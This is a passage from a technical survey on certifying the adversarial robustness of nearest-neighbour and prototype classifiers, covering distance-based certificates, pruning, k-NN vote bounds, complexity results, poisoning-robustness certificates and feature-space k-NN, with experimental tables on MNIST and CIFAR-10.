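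Even in the hard cases, some certificates may be easy to compute. The half-gap certificate needs only two distances whenever the same norm picks the neighbour and measures the change. With the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to a single bisector is also quick to compute, although the exact radius is not. With the ℓ1 norm, even the distance to one bisector is NP-hard to compute if the change is measured in the ℓ1 or Euclidean norm. The exact radius for 1-NN is easy to compute with Euclidean distance because the bisectors are flat, but a certificate requires only the triangle inequality.

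### Is 1-NN more robust than a network?

On MNIST, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, 1-NN has an exact error of 27.06%, while a verifier could not rule out an error of 100% for a convolutional network. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a plain four-layer network and mention no training for certification.

Wong and Kolter's certified network, by comparison, has an error of at most 5.82% at the same radius. Voráček and Hein also list a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines linear and interval bounds. Its certified robust accuracy is 93.0% at radius 0.3, so its error at radius 0.1 is at most 7%. The experiment is good evidence that 1-NN is easier to certify than an ordinary network, but not that it is more robust than a network built to be certified.

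On Fashion-MNIST, the exact error of 1-NN was 78.25% under attack and 23.47% without one. Wang, Liu and colleagues say they do not consider 1-NN the better model, and they expect it to do badly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Removing stored points

For 1-NN, one counterpart of certified training is choosing which points to store. Yang and colleagues propose adversarial pruning, which keeps the largest subset of the training data in which points with different labels are at least 2r apart.

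The half-gap certificate shows why pruning helps. At a stored point that remains after pruning, the distance to its own class is zero and the distance to any other class is at least 2r, so the certificate is at least r. For a new input at distance s from the nearest remaining point, every point of another class is at least 2r − s away, so the certificate is at least r − s. Pruning therefore guarantees robustness only for inputs within r of a remaining point.

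To choose which points to remove, Yang and colleagues draw a graph that links every pair of differently labelled points less than 2r apart. They then remove the fewest points that leave no links, which is the minimum vertex cover problem. With two classes, a fast matching algorithm solves it exactly. With three or more, it is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary. The remaining classes are at least 2r apart either way, so an imperfect solution removes more data than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Gottlieb and colleagues had already used the same computation to choose which training points to remove to get a smaller Lipschitz constant.

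In the earlier island example, the classifier stores "dog" at −1 and 1 and "cat" at 0. With r = 0.4, every link is longer than 0.8, so nothing changes. With r = 0.6, the cat is too close to both dogs. Deleting the cat breaks both links, and the pruned classifier answers "dog" everywhere. Smoothing with strong noise caused the same loss, which is harmful unless the cat was a labelling mistake, in which case it is useful.

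Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class data sets with r = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, after reducing the image data to 25 dimensions. Pruning increased the average exact radius of 1-NN on all nine, by factors between 1.19 and 4.69. An earlier method by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also removes points but keeps those it identifies as reliably labelled. It did as well as pruning on four data sets and worse on five. These averages cover only inputs that the classifier gets right, so they don't show how pruning affects accuracy.

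The two pruning methods are designed to approach different limits. The method of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri makes 1-NN approach the Bayes optimal rule wherever that rule is robust. But *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* gives an example in which the Bayes optimal rule is not robust at radius r for any input, because the more likely label switches back and forth within every stretch of length r. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time in this example, and no perturbation can change its answer.

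Yang and colleagues define the r-optimal classifier as the one that is both correct and robust at radius r on the largest possible share of inputs. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* proves that nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on pruned data approach this optimum as the training set grows, at any radius slightly smaller than r. Pruning thus prevents noisy labels from shrinking the robustness radius of 1-NN towards zero.

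### Learning the stored points

A nearest prototype classifier assigns each input the label of the closest prototype, so every certificate for 1-NN also applies to it. Its prototypes can be moved during training, much as a network's weights are adjusted.

Voráček and Hein train the prototypes to make the bisector certificate as large as possible, averaged over the training images. Each image's certificate counts only up to a limit R, so that training doesn't widen the margins of easy images while narrowing those of difficult ones. For a misclassified image, the distance counts as negative, so moving the boundary past the image raises the average. They also tighten the certificates by using the fact that an attacked image must still have pixel values between 0 and 1. Training took a few hours on a laptop.

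The table gives the percentage certified robust accuracy on MNIST at three Euclidean radii. The figures for the prototypes and 1-NN are exact. The first two rows both use prototypes, but Saralajew and colleagues trained theirs in 2020 with a loss based on the half-gap certificate.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | 1.5 | 1.58 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, Voráček and Hein | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
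| Prototypes, Saralajew and colleagues | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1-NN | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| GloRo network | 97.0 | – | 62.8 | – |
| Network with orthogonal convolutions | 98.1 | – | 61.0 | – |
| Smoothed network, σ = 0.5 | 98.7 | 81.8 | – | 0 |
| Smoothed network, σ = 1 | 93.7 | 62.7 | – | 44.9 |

At radius 1.58, learning the prototypes raised certified accuracy from 47.3% for 1-NN to 73.0%, using 4,000 prototypes instead of the full training set. The best deterministic network in this 2022 comparison had a certified accuracy of 62.8%. That network may still be more robust than the prototype classifier, because its accuracy under attack was 81.9% and its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between those two values. Voráček and Hein trained the comparison's network with orthogonal convolutions themselves, and they say that they probably did not adapt its CIFAR-10 design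 to MNIST in the best way.

Randomized smoothing beats the prototypes at radius 1.5, with 81.8% against 75.5%, although its guarantee is probabilistic. Its score drops to zero at radius 2 because, with 100,000 samples, noise of σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above about 1.9. With stronger noise, smoothing can certify radius 2, but it does worse than the prototypes in every column.

The choice of certificate matters as much as the training. Saralajew and colleagues certified an accuracy of 34.4% at radius 1.58 for their own prototypes, using half the gap between distances. The exact calculation gives 67.1% for the same classifier. Voráček and Hein's bisector bounds certify 67% for their own prototypes and take under two seconds for the whole test set. The exact calculation gives 73.0% for those prototypes and takes about half a second per image.

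In the ℓ∞ norm, the best network has a certified accuracy of 93.1% at radius 0.3, compared with 80.8% for the best prototypes, which use ℓ∞ distance. But prototypes with Euclidean distance have an advantage when the attacker may choose among norms. Voráček and Hein allowed changes of up to 1 in the ℓ1 norm, 0.3 in the Euclidean norm or 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Their prototypes were robust to all three on 85.8% of images, compared with a certified 79.2% for a network trained specifically for several norms.

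On CIFAR-10 the prototypes have much lower certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks. At Euclidean radius 36/255 they reach 41.9%, while the best Lipschitz network in the 2022 comparison had 60.7% and LipNeXt has since reached over 70%. The prototypes classify 49.2% of unaltered images correctly. Voráček and Hein blame the low accuracy on the Euclidean distance, which can be large between two photographs of the same kind of animal because almost every pixel can differ. They also trained prototypes with a perceptual distance computed by a neural network.

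## Certifying a vote among several neighbours

In 1-NN, a mislabelled training point determines the answer everywhere in its cell. A larger k lets other neighbours outvote it, but the distance to the nearest point of each class then no longer determines the answer. With two classes and an odd k, the winner is the class whose (k + 1)/2-th nearest point is closer, and the distances to these two points change as gradually as the nearest-point distances do.

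### The first class to reach a majority

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and k is odd. A class then needs m = (k + 1)/2 votes to win. For k = 3, m is 2.

When a ball growing around the input first contains m stored points of one class, it contains at most m − 1 points of the other class, so at most 2m − 1 = k points in all. These points are all among the k nearest, so the class that reached m first wins the vote. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) use this description of the rule in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* to study how hard it is to explain a k-NN answer.

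Let a be the distance from the input to its m-th nearest A point, and b the distance to its m-th nearest B point. If there are no ties, A wins exactly when a is less than b.

If the input moves by t, the m closest A points are at most a + t away, so the m-th distance grows by at most t. As with the nearest point, it also shrinks by at most t. Each m-th distance therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the answer cannot change until the input has moved by

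(b − a)/2.

For k = 1 this is the half-gap certificate of the 1-NN rule.

In the earlier example on a line, the classifier stores points labelled A at −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02 and points labelled B at 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, with k = 3. The inputs −0.02 and −5 both get a 3–0 vote, but the distances to their second-nearest neighbours differ.

| Input | Second-nearest A | Second-nearest B | Certificate | True radius |
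|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −5 | 3.99 | 6.01 | 1.01 | 5 |

The certificate is exact at −0.02, which lies between the two classes. It is not exact at −5, because moving the input to the right leaves the gap at 2.02 until the input reaches A's points.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a class can win with fewer than m votes. Suppose k = 5 and the seven nearest points have these labels and distances:

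| Label | A | A | B | C | D | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

A wins with two of the five votes, although B is the first class to reach three points. Comparing m-th distances would therefore give the wrong answer.

If A has at least m votes, one can treat all the other classes as a single rival. Then b is the distance to the m-th nearest point with a label other than A, and half the gap certifies that A keeps its absolute majority.

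Certifying a narrower win takes more comparisons. In the example, A wins as long as it has at least two votes and every rival has at most one. A keeps two votes as long as its second-nearest point, at 1.1, is closer than the fourth-nearest point outside A, at 2.0, which is a gap of 0.9. B has at most one vote as long as its second-nearest point, at 2.0, is farther away than the fourth-nearest point outside B, at 1.4, which is a gap of 0.6. The gaps for C and D are larger than B's. All these distances have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so half the smallest gap, 0.3, is a valid certificate.

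### Bisectors for a larger k

With Euclidean distance, measuring to the bisectors again gives a larger certificate. Wang, Liu and colleagues extend their 1-NN bound to two-class votes with any odd k. Let Cᵢⱼ be the distance from the input to the bisector between xᵢ, a stored point of the winning class, and xⱼ, a stored point of the rival class. If the input is on xⱼ's side of the bisector, Cᵢⱼ is zero.

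1. For the rival to win, m of its points must each be at least as close to the input as all but m − 1 points of the winning class.
2. Consider one rival point xⱼ. The attacker can ignore m − 1 points of the winning class, and at best these are the ones with the farthest bisectors. The attacker must still reach the m-th farthest, so bringing xⱼ close enough takes a move of at least the m-th largest Cᵢⱼ. Call this distance Dⱼ.
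3. The attacker needs m such rival points. Even the cheapest choice includes one whose Dⱼ is at least the m-th smallest.

The certificate is therefore the m-th smallest value of Dⱼ. For the input −5 in the example, m is 2 and the distances to the bisectors are as follows.

| Rival point | Bisector with −1.02 | Bisector with −1.01 | Bisector with −1.00 | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.990 | 4.995 | 5.000 | 4.995 |
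| 1.01 | 4.995 | 5.000 | 5.005 | 5.000 |
| 1.02 | 5.000 | 5.005 | 5.010 | 5.005 |

The second smallest value in the last column is 5.000, the true radius. The distance to a bisector is always at least half the difference between the distances to its two points, so this certificate is at least as large as the one from the m-th distances. The time to compute it does not depend on k.

The certificate is much less tight on real images. Wang, Liu and colleagues classified handwritten zeros and eights from MNIST and averaged the certificate over 100 correctly classified test images. They compared it with the smallest changes their best attack found.

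| k | Average certificate | Average successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

The true average radius lies between the two figures. At k = 1 the certificate is 91% of the attack's size, but at k = 9 it is 58%. The classifier may well become more robust as k grows, since the attacks get larger, but the certificates don't prove this because they get slightly smaller.

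One reason for the gap between the bound and the attacks is that the bound relies on a single bisector. With k = 9, an attacker has to move the input to a point where five rival points are closer than nearly every point of the winning class. The bound measures only the distance to the farthest bisector the attacker must cross, and doesn't account for the need to cross all of them in a single move. The other possible reason is that the attacks are larger than necessary, which only an exact calculation or a better attack can settle.

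### Why the exact radius takes so long to compute

For 1-NN, Wang, Liu and colleagues find the exact radius by solving at most one quadratic program per rival point. For a larger k, they need one program for each way to choose m rival points and ignore m − 1 points of the winning class, where m = (k + 1)/2. With 1,000 stored points in each class, that means 1,000 programs for k = 1, about 500 million for k = 3 and about 83 trillion for k = 5.

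For any fixed odd k, this number is still polynomial in the number of stored points. Barceló and colleagues use this to prove that, with two classes and Euclidean distance, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a change of a given size can alter the answer. However, k appears in the exponent, so doubling the data might multiply the time by 8 for one value of k and by 64 for a larger one.

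A better algorithm would be one in which k affects the running time only by a constant factor, so that doubling the data multiplies the time by the same amount for every k. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard, which rules out such an algorithm unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Their proof starts from the clique problem, in which the task is to decide whether a network contains m points that are all linked to one another. For networks whose points all have the same number of links, they turn this problem into a question about a (2m − 1)-NN classifier. Finding m rival points that can outvote the others near an input is therefore at least as hard as finding m mutually linked points. If k is part of the input instead of fixed in advance, the problem is NP-complete.

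The problem is also NP-complete with the ℓ1 distance, and for inputs made only of zeros and ones if the distance counts the positions that differ. These are worst-case results. In experiments with a single neighbour, Barceló and colleagues could solve even the NP-hard problems in under two minutes for data sets with thousands of points, each with hundreds of input values. For one black-and-white image of a four, they found that the closest image that 1-NN classifies as a nine differs in 13 of the 784 pixels.

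### Searching outwards through the cells

Most combinations of points have cells that are far from the input or empty. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, avoid listing them all by starting at the input and moving outwards:

1. Find the order-k cell that contains the input, and measure the distance from the input to each of its walls.
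2. Cross the closest wall not yet crossed, into the cell on the other side.
3. If the vote in that cell has a different winner, stop. The distance to the wall is the robustness radius.
4. Otherwise add the new cell's walls to the list and go back to step 2.

From the input −0.02 in the example, the search first crosses the wall at −0.01, where the vote becomes 2–1 for A. It then crosses the wall at 0, where B wins, and returns the exact radius of 0.02.

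If the search runs out of time, the distance to the last wall it crossed is still a valid certificate, because the search has already checked everything closer. From −5, for example, crossing one wall certifies a radius of 4.99. Given enough time, the search returns the exact radius.

Each cell takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 stored points and k = 5, a cell can have up to 49,975 walls, and finding the distance to each one requires solving a quadratic program. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that when the input crosses a wall, the new neighbour must share an ordinary Voronoi wall with at least one of the current k neighbours. This would rule out most candidates, but finding the ordinary Voronoi walls is also slow when inputs have many dimensions.

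For k above 1, the search therefore considers only a fixed number of the stored points closest to each current neighbour. It can then miss a wall and the cell behind it, so the change it finds may not be the smallest, and stopping early no longer gives a certificate.

Even so, the search is a strong attack. It found smaller average changes than three earlier attacks on all seven data sets tested for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of the seven for k = 7. It sometimes took ten times as long as the next best attack. On two classes of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, its changes were smaller than those found by Wang, Liu and colleagues' attack, by 8% for k = 3 and 16% for k = 7. Some of the widening gap in their results for zeros and eights is therefore probably due to their attack, not the certificate.

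### Bounding all the distances at once

Another approach, similar to bound propagation, starts from the box of inputs an attacker can reach by changing each value by up to ε and computes a range for the distance to every stored point. If a point is certain to be among the k nearest, its vote is certain to count.

In the line example, suppose the attacker can move the input −5 by up to t. The ranges for the two second-nearest distances overlap once t reaches 1.01, so at best they give the half-gap certificate again. As with neural networks, the ranges don't reflect that all the distances depend on the same input.

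A zonotope keeps track of this dependence by representing every quantity as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Let the altered input be −5 + te, where e is the unknown. As long as the input is to the left of all the stored points, its distance is 3.99 − te to the point −1.01 and 6.01 − te to the point 1.01. Subtracting the first distance from the second cancels e, so the difference is 2.02 for every such input.

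If t is large enough for the input to pass −1.01, that distance bends, and the zonotope covers the bend with a band between two parallel lines. Zonotopes still certify any t below 4.99, as linear bounds did. With several input values, Euclidean distance also involves squares. A zonotope has to approximate each square separately, so it sometimes does worse than plain ranges.

The program then uses the distances to give each class a range of votes, from the number it is sure to get to the most it might get. It can tighten these ranges because the votes must add up to k. For example, suppose k is 5 and there are two classes, A with between 2 and 5 votes and B with between 0 and 2. Since B gets at most 2 votes, A must get at least 3, so A wins.

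In 2024, a verifier from the University of Padua combined these steps. On several data sets, it proved more than 90% of the answers stable when each input value could change by up to 2% of its range, for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. Zonotopes usually certified more inputs than plain ranges, often many more. The method is sound, so it never certifies an answer that an attacker could change, but it is incomplete, so it can fail to certify a stable answer.

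### An exact method based on a graph

*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents a method that is both sound and complete. It combines a graph of the stored points with a division of the space into hypercubes (boxes with equal sides). The graph's edges show which points are closer to the attacker's region than others. The method follows paths of k points that could be the nearest neighbours and collects the winning labels. If it finds only one label, no change within the region can alter the answer.

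The line example shows how such a graph helps. Suppose the input is −0.02 and the attacker can move it by up to 0.014. Draw an arrow from one stored point to another whenever the first is closer to every input within reach. These arrows settle the order of every A–B pair except −1.02 and 1.00, either of which may be closer. Any three nearest neighbours must include every point that has an arrow to one of them, which leaves only two possible sets:

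- −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02, with a 3–0 vote for A
- −1.00, −1.01 and 1.00, with a 2–1 vote for A

A wins with both sets, so the answer is certain even though the neighbours are not.

Comparing stored points in pairs can fail to certify a safe answer. Suppose a 1-NN classifier stores two points labelled A, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and one labelled B, at (0, 2.5), and the attacker can change each coordinate of the input (0, 0) by up to 1. The answer is safe because at least one A point is closer than B wherever the attacker moves the input. But B is closer than (1, 0) when the input is at (−1, 1), and closer than (−1, 0) when the input is at (1, 1). Neither A point therefore has an arrow to B, so the graph can't rule B out.

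Cutting the attacker's square in half solves the problem. In the right half, (1, 0) is always closer than B, and in the left half, (−1, 0) is. Each half therefore has the missing arrow, and A wins in both. A complete verifier for ReLU networks also splits a problem when a quick bound fails, but it splits on which neurons are active.

Ranzato and colleagues report that their method certifies significantly more inputs than earlier ones and is still scalable. Splitting still has to be selective, because halving every side of a 30-dimensional box would produce more than a billion smaller boxes.

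Decision trees are step functions too. A tree applies a series of tests such as "is this value above 0.3?", which divide the input space into boxes, and its output is constant on each box. For a single tree, measuring the distance to every box with a different output gives the exact robustness radius, much like checking the cells one at a time for 1-NN. In an ensemble, many trees vote or add up their scores, so the output depends on which combination of boxes contains the input. With 100 trees of 8 boxes each, there are up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, although most are empty. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that finding the smallest perturbation that changes a tree ensemble's output is NP-hard. As with neighbours, a single step function is easy to certify exactly, and the difficulty comes from combining many of them. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that their outward search would also work for trees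 and forests.

### What the number of votes does certify

The number of votes limits how much damage an attacker can do by tampering with the training data, but it doesn't determine how far the input can move without changing the prediction. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can add, remove or change a limited number of training examples in any way.

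Changing one example replaces at most one of the k neighbours. If the attacker removes a neighbour, the next closest point takes its place, and if the attacker adds a closer point, it pushes out the farthest neighbour. At worst, one vote moves from the winning class to its closest rival, which reduces the margin M by two. If the rival would win a tie, the answer therefore stays the same as long as the number of altered examples is at most

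⌈M/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the winning class would win a tie, replace M by M + 1.

In the line example, the 3–0 vote for A guarantees that altering any one training example leaves the answer unchanged. This holds for both −0.02 and −5, although their robustness radii differ greatly. If k is 5,000 and the vote is 4,000 to 600, the answer stays the same even after 1,699 training examples are altered.

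This is a margin certificate that measures change by the number of altered examples instead of the distance the input moves. Altering one example changes each class's vote count by at most one, so each count has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under this measure.

The earlier certificate for smoothed k-NN against backdoors holds only if the combined size of the patterns that an attacker adds stays within a limit. Jia and colleagues limit only how many examples the attacker alters, and each of those can change completely. Their certificate also covers backdoor attacks, because the same formula can be applied to a test image that already contains the attacker's pattern.

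### Comparing the vote with ensembles of trained models

Other certified defences against poisoning also take a vote, but among models trained on different parts of the data. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into separate parts and trains one model on each. By altering an example, an attacker can move it from one part to another and corrupt two voters. Bagging trains each model on a random sample, so one example can corrupt every model whose sample includes it, whereas in k-NN it corrupts only one voter.

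Jia and colleagues tested this on MNIST with k = 5,000, using standard hand-designed image features and the ℓ1 distance. They also tested radius nearest neighbours, a variant in which every stored point within a fixed distance of the input votes. When an attacker could alter 1,000 training examples, the certified accuracy of this variant was 22.9% higher than that of bagging and 40.8% higher than that of Deep Partition Aggregation. They had tuned all the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack.

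Part of this advantage comes from certifying several test inputs together, which works for the radius variant but not for k-NN. Suppose two test inputs have different predicted labels, each label leads by five votes, and the attacker can alter three training examples. Moving all three next to an input as votes for the rival label reduces the lead to two. If two of those examples were previously votes for the predicted label, the lead falls to zero, and we assume the rival wins ties. The attacker can change either answer this way, but changing both would require altering at least four examples, two with each predicted label. At least one answer is therefore safe, although neither can be certified on its own.

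With k-NN, an attacker can push a neighbour out of the vote just by adding a point, so this counting argument fails. On MNIST with 1,000 altered examples, certifying inputs jointly raised the radius variant's certified accuracy by 15.1%.

In these experiments, raising k made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the attacker altered more examples, but lowered accuracy when there was no attack. The comparison with ensembles may also favour the nearest-neighbour rules, because it measures only the robustness each method can prove. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues argue in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that existing certificates for ensembles are too conservative because they treat every trained model as a black box. Their own method certifies such ensembles against attackers who change only training labels.

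Even for k-NN, checking every possible set of poisoned examples would take far too long, since there are about 10⁴¹ ways to remove 10 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) reduces the number of cases by considering only how many removed points have each label. With ten classes, there are 92,378 ways to divide ten removals among the labels. The quick test based on these counts is sound but incomplete, so any answer it can't certify needs a closer check.

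## Nearest neighbours on features computed by a network

The nearest-neighbour certificates cover whatever distance the rule uses, but the distance between pixel values is a poor guide to the content of natural photographs. 1-NN with pixel distance classifies only about a third of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Researchers therefore often compare images by their features, the lists of numbers that one layer of a neural network computes. This improves accuracy, but a small change to an image can now cause a large change in its features, so a certificate again requires smoothness, in the network rather than in the vote.

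### Why pixel distances fail

If a 32 × 32 grey-scale picture has vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √1,024 = 32, the largest possible for this size. A plain grey picture is only 16 from either of them. The two striped pictures look alike to a person, but 1-NN would match each of them with the plain grey one.

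Photographs have a milder form of the same problem, since a small shift or a different background changes most of the pixels. A network trained on images can learn features that stay nearly the same under such changes.

### Deep k-NN

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes a method that finds, for each layer of a network, the training images whose output at that layer is closest to that of the new image. The method then counts how many of these neighbours have a label other than the predicted one. A higher count means that the training data support the prediction less, and it lowers a score called credibility. On rotated or otherwise distorted images, and on images from classes absent from training, credibility was below 10%, while an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

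They argue that an adversarial example has the features of its true class in the early layers and gradually takes on those of another class in later layers, so its nearest neighbours at different layers should belong to different classes. Checking for this can detect attacks but provides no certified radius.

In *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin (2019) attacked the method by altering images so that their features moved towards those of another class at all layers at once. The attack reduced accuracy from 98.83% to zero, changing images by an average Euclidean distance of 2.164. The attack that Papernot and McDaniel had used left accuracy at 16.02%, despite a larger average change of 3.459. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show how many of the altered images a credibility threshold would have caught.

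A simpler version uses the features of one layer and replaces the rest of the network with a vote among the nearest neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) tried this with k = 75 in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the average Euclidean size of the change that an attack needed.

| Network | Its own answers | k-NN on its features |
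|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.8%, 1.47 | 98.7%, 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.0%, 0.21 | 93.0%, 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacked images | 80.5%, 1.24 | 79.5%, 2.30 |

The vote seems to help in two cases and hurt in one. But the two columns come from different attacks, and both give only upper bounds on the true radius, so some of the apparent gain may just mean that the vote is harder to attack.

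Sitawarin and Wagner also measured how steeply the features change with the image. At the third layer of the ordinary MNIST network, the steepest slope averaged 26 over a thousand test images. For an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it, the average was 1.5. The autoencoder was also much harder to attack. Attacks had to change an image by 3.07 on average, although the autoencoder's accuracy was only 95.1%.

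### The two-part certificate

Let φ be the network that computes the features, with Lipschitz constant L, and suppose that the classifier on top of it has a certificate of r in feature space. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the features move by at most L‖δ‖. As long as this is less than r, the answer stays the same. The certificate for the image is therefore

r / L.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves this for any classifier and any pair of distances, and calls the theorem "somewhat trivial". For 1-NN, r can be half the gap between the input's distance to the nearest stored point of the winning class and its distance to the nearest stored point of any other class, with both distances measured between features. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) derives this version, in which the certificate is the gap divided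 by 2L. If the distance between features is Euclidean, the bisector certificate or the exact quadratic program gives a larger r.

Wu and colleagues left larger values of k to future work, and Sitawarin and Wagner expected a bound for them to be complicated. But with two classes and an odd k, the distances to the (k + 1)/2-th nearest point of each class are enough to certify a radius in feature space. Dividing that radius by L, the network's Lipschitz constant, gives a certified radius in input space.

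Dividing by L can make the certificate much smaller than it needs to be. Suppose φ doubles the first of two input numbers and halves the second. The classifier stores "cat" at (0, 0) and "dog" at (0, 8), whose features are (0, 0) and (0, 4). At the input (0, 0), half the gap is 2 and L is 2, so the certificate is 1. But the answer changes only when the second number reaches 4. L is 2 because φ doubles the first number, even though that number doesn't affect the decision.

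As with score margins, shrinking the features doesn't improve the guarantee, because the distances between them shrink by the same factor as L. The guarantee depends on how far apart the network keeps the classes relative to its steepest slope.

Khan and colleagues try to control that slope during training. For each training image x, they add random noise to get a nearby image y, and they add a penalty of

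max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

to the loss. On MNIST, a classifier with one learned prototype per class on top of such a network kept about 52.9% accuracy under a strong gradient attack of size 0.20, while the networks trained without the penalty collapsed. But the penalty checks only randomly chosen pairs of images, and an attacker looks for the worst pair. Even a penalty of zero would not prove that L holds, and Khan and colleagues accordingly describe their results as empirical.

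### 1-NN inside a Lipschitz autoencoder

Sitawarin and Wagner obtained real certificates by building the first half of the autoencoder from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This makes L equal to 1, so half the gap between feature distances is a valid radius for the image. During training, they also pushed images of different classes apart in the bottleneck, the narrow layer in the middle. They then ran 1-NN on the MNIST test images at each layer.

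| Where 1-NN measures distance | Accuracy | Average certificate | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.83% | 0.957 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.01% | 0.858 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second layer | 97.23% | 0.782 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.45% | 0.430 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Bottleneck | 97.52% | 0.391 | 26.7% | 0.01% |

Going from the pixels to the bottleneck corrected 69 of the 10,000 answers and cost 59% of the average certificate.

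The certificates shrink because a layer with a constant of at most 1 can never move two images further apart. The distance to the nearest image of another class therefore stays the same or falls at each layer, and the certificate can be at most half that distance. A network that preserved every distance would avoid the loss, but this one was far from doing so.

Features could still improve the certificate if the network reduced distances within each class by more than it reduced distances between classes. Suppose the nearest image of the same class is 6 away and the nearest of another class is 8 away, which gives a certificate of 1. If the network reduces these distances to 1 and 6, the certificate rises to 2.5. In this experiment, the gap between the two distances shrank instead.

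An attack on the first-layer version needed an average change of 1.82, about twice the average certificate. Part of the difference comes from using half the gap. On pixels, half the gap certified 9.8% of the test images at radius 1.5, whereas the exact calculation of Voráček and Hein certifies 52.1% for 1-NN on the same data set. Measuring to the bisectors between features would also have given a valid certificate.

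### Prototypes in a perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein also trained prototypes for CIFAR-10 on features from AlexNet, an early image network. They scaled the list of channel values at each position in several of its layers to length 1. The Euclidean distance between two images' lists, taken together, is a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

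These prototypes classified 80.3% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 40.5% at the LPIPS radius used to compare methods. They classified 70.3% correctly under an attack at that radius, so their true accuracy against such attacks lies between 40.5% and 70.3%. Saralajew and colleagues' prototypes, which use pixel distances, classified 48.6% of unaltered images correctly. A ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on perceptual attacks had 71.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 9.8% under attack.

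The certificates exclude some points in feature space that no image can reach. The scaled feature vectors always have length 1, and AlexNet's features are never negative, so an attacker can't produce features that violate either constraint. Using these constraints made the certificates much larger.

These results hold for changes measured by LPIPS. When Voráček and Hein let an attacker change each pixel value by a fixed amount, accuracy fell to 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. The certificates are still correct, because a tiny change to every pixel can be a large change in LPIPS. The second part of the proof, a limit on how fast AlexNet's features change with the pixels, is missing.

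Multiplying AlexNet's layer constants would not give that limit, because scaling a list to length 1 has no Lipschitz constant. The lists (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are 0.014 apart before scaling and 1.41 apart after it, which is a hundred times as far. This factor grows without limit as the lists get shorter.

*LipSim* (2023) presents a perceptual distance that does have a limit on how fast it can change. It passes images through a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, then projects the features onto a ball of radius 1. The projection shortens feature vectors longer than 1, leaves the rest unchanged, and never increases the distance between two vectors. The resulting similarity scores have certified bounds under changes to the pixels.

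A certified distance can still fail outside its certified radius. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests nearest-neighbour search with several networks, including versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The attacker alters an image to move its features as far as possible, which doesn't require knowing which images are stored. Under this attack, one CLIP model trained for robustness still retrieved images with the right content, but LipSim, which is certified, did not. The CLIP model has no certificate, so the evidence for its robustness is only experimental.

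### Averaging the features over noise

Two papers from 2022 apply randomized smoothing to features instead of labels. Both replace φ(x) with g(x), the average of φ over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and then look for the nearest neighbour of g(x).

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) applies this to classes not seen in training. Each new class has a few labelled examples, and its prototype is the average of their features. If every feature vector has length 1, g has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, for any network.

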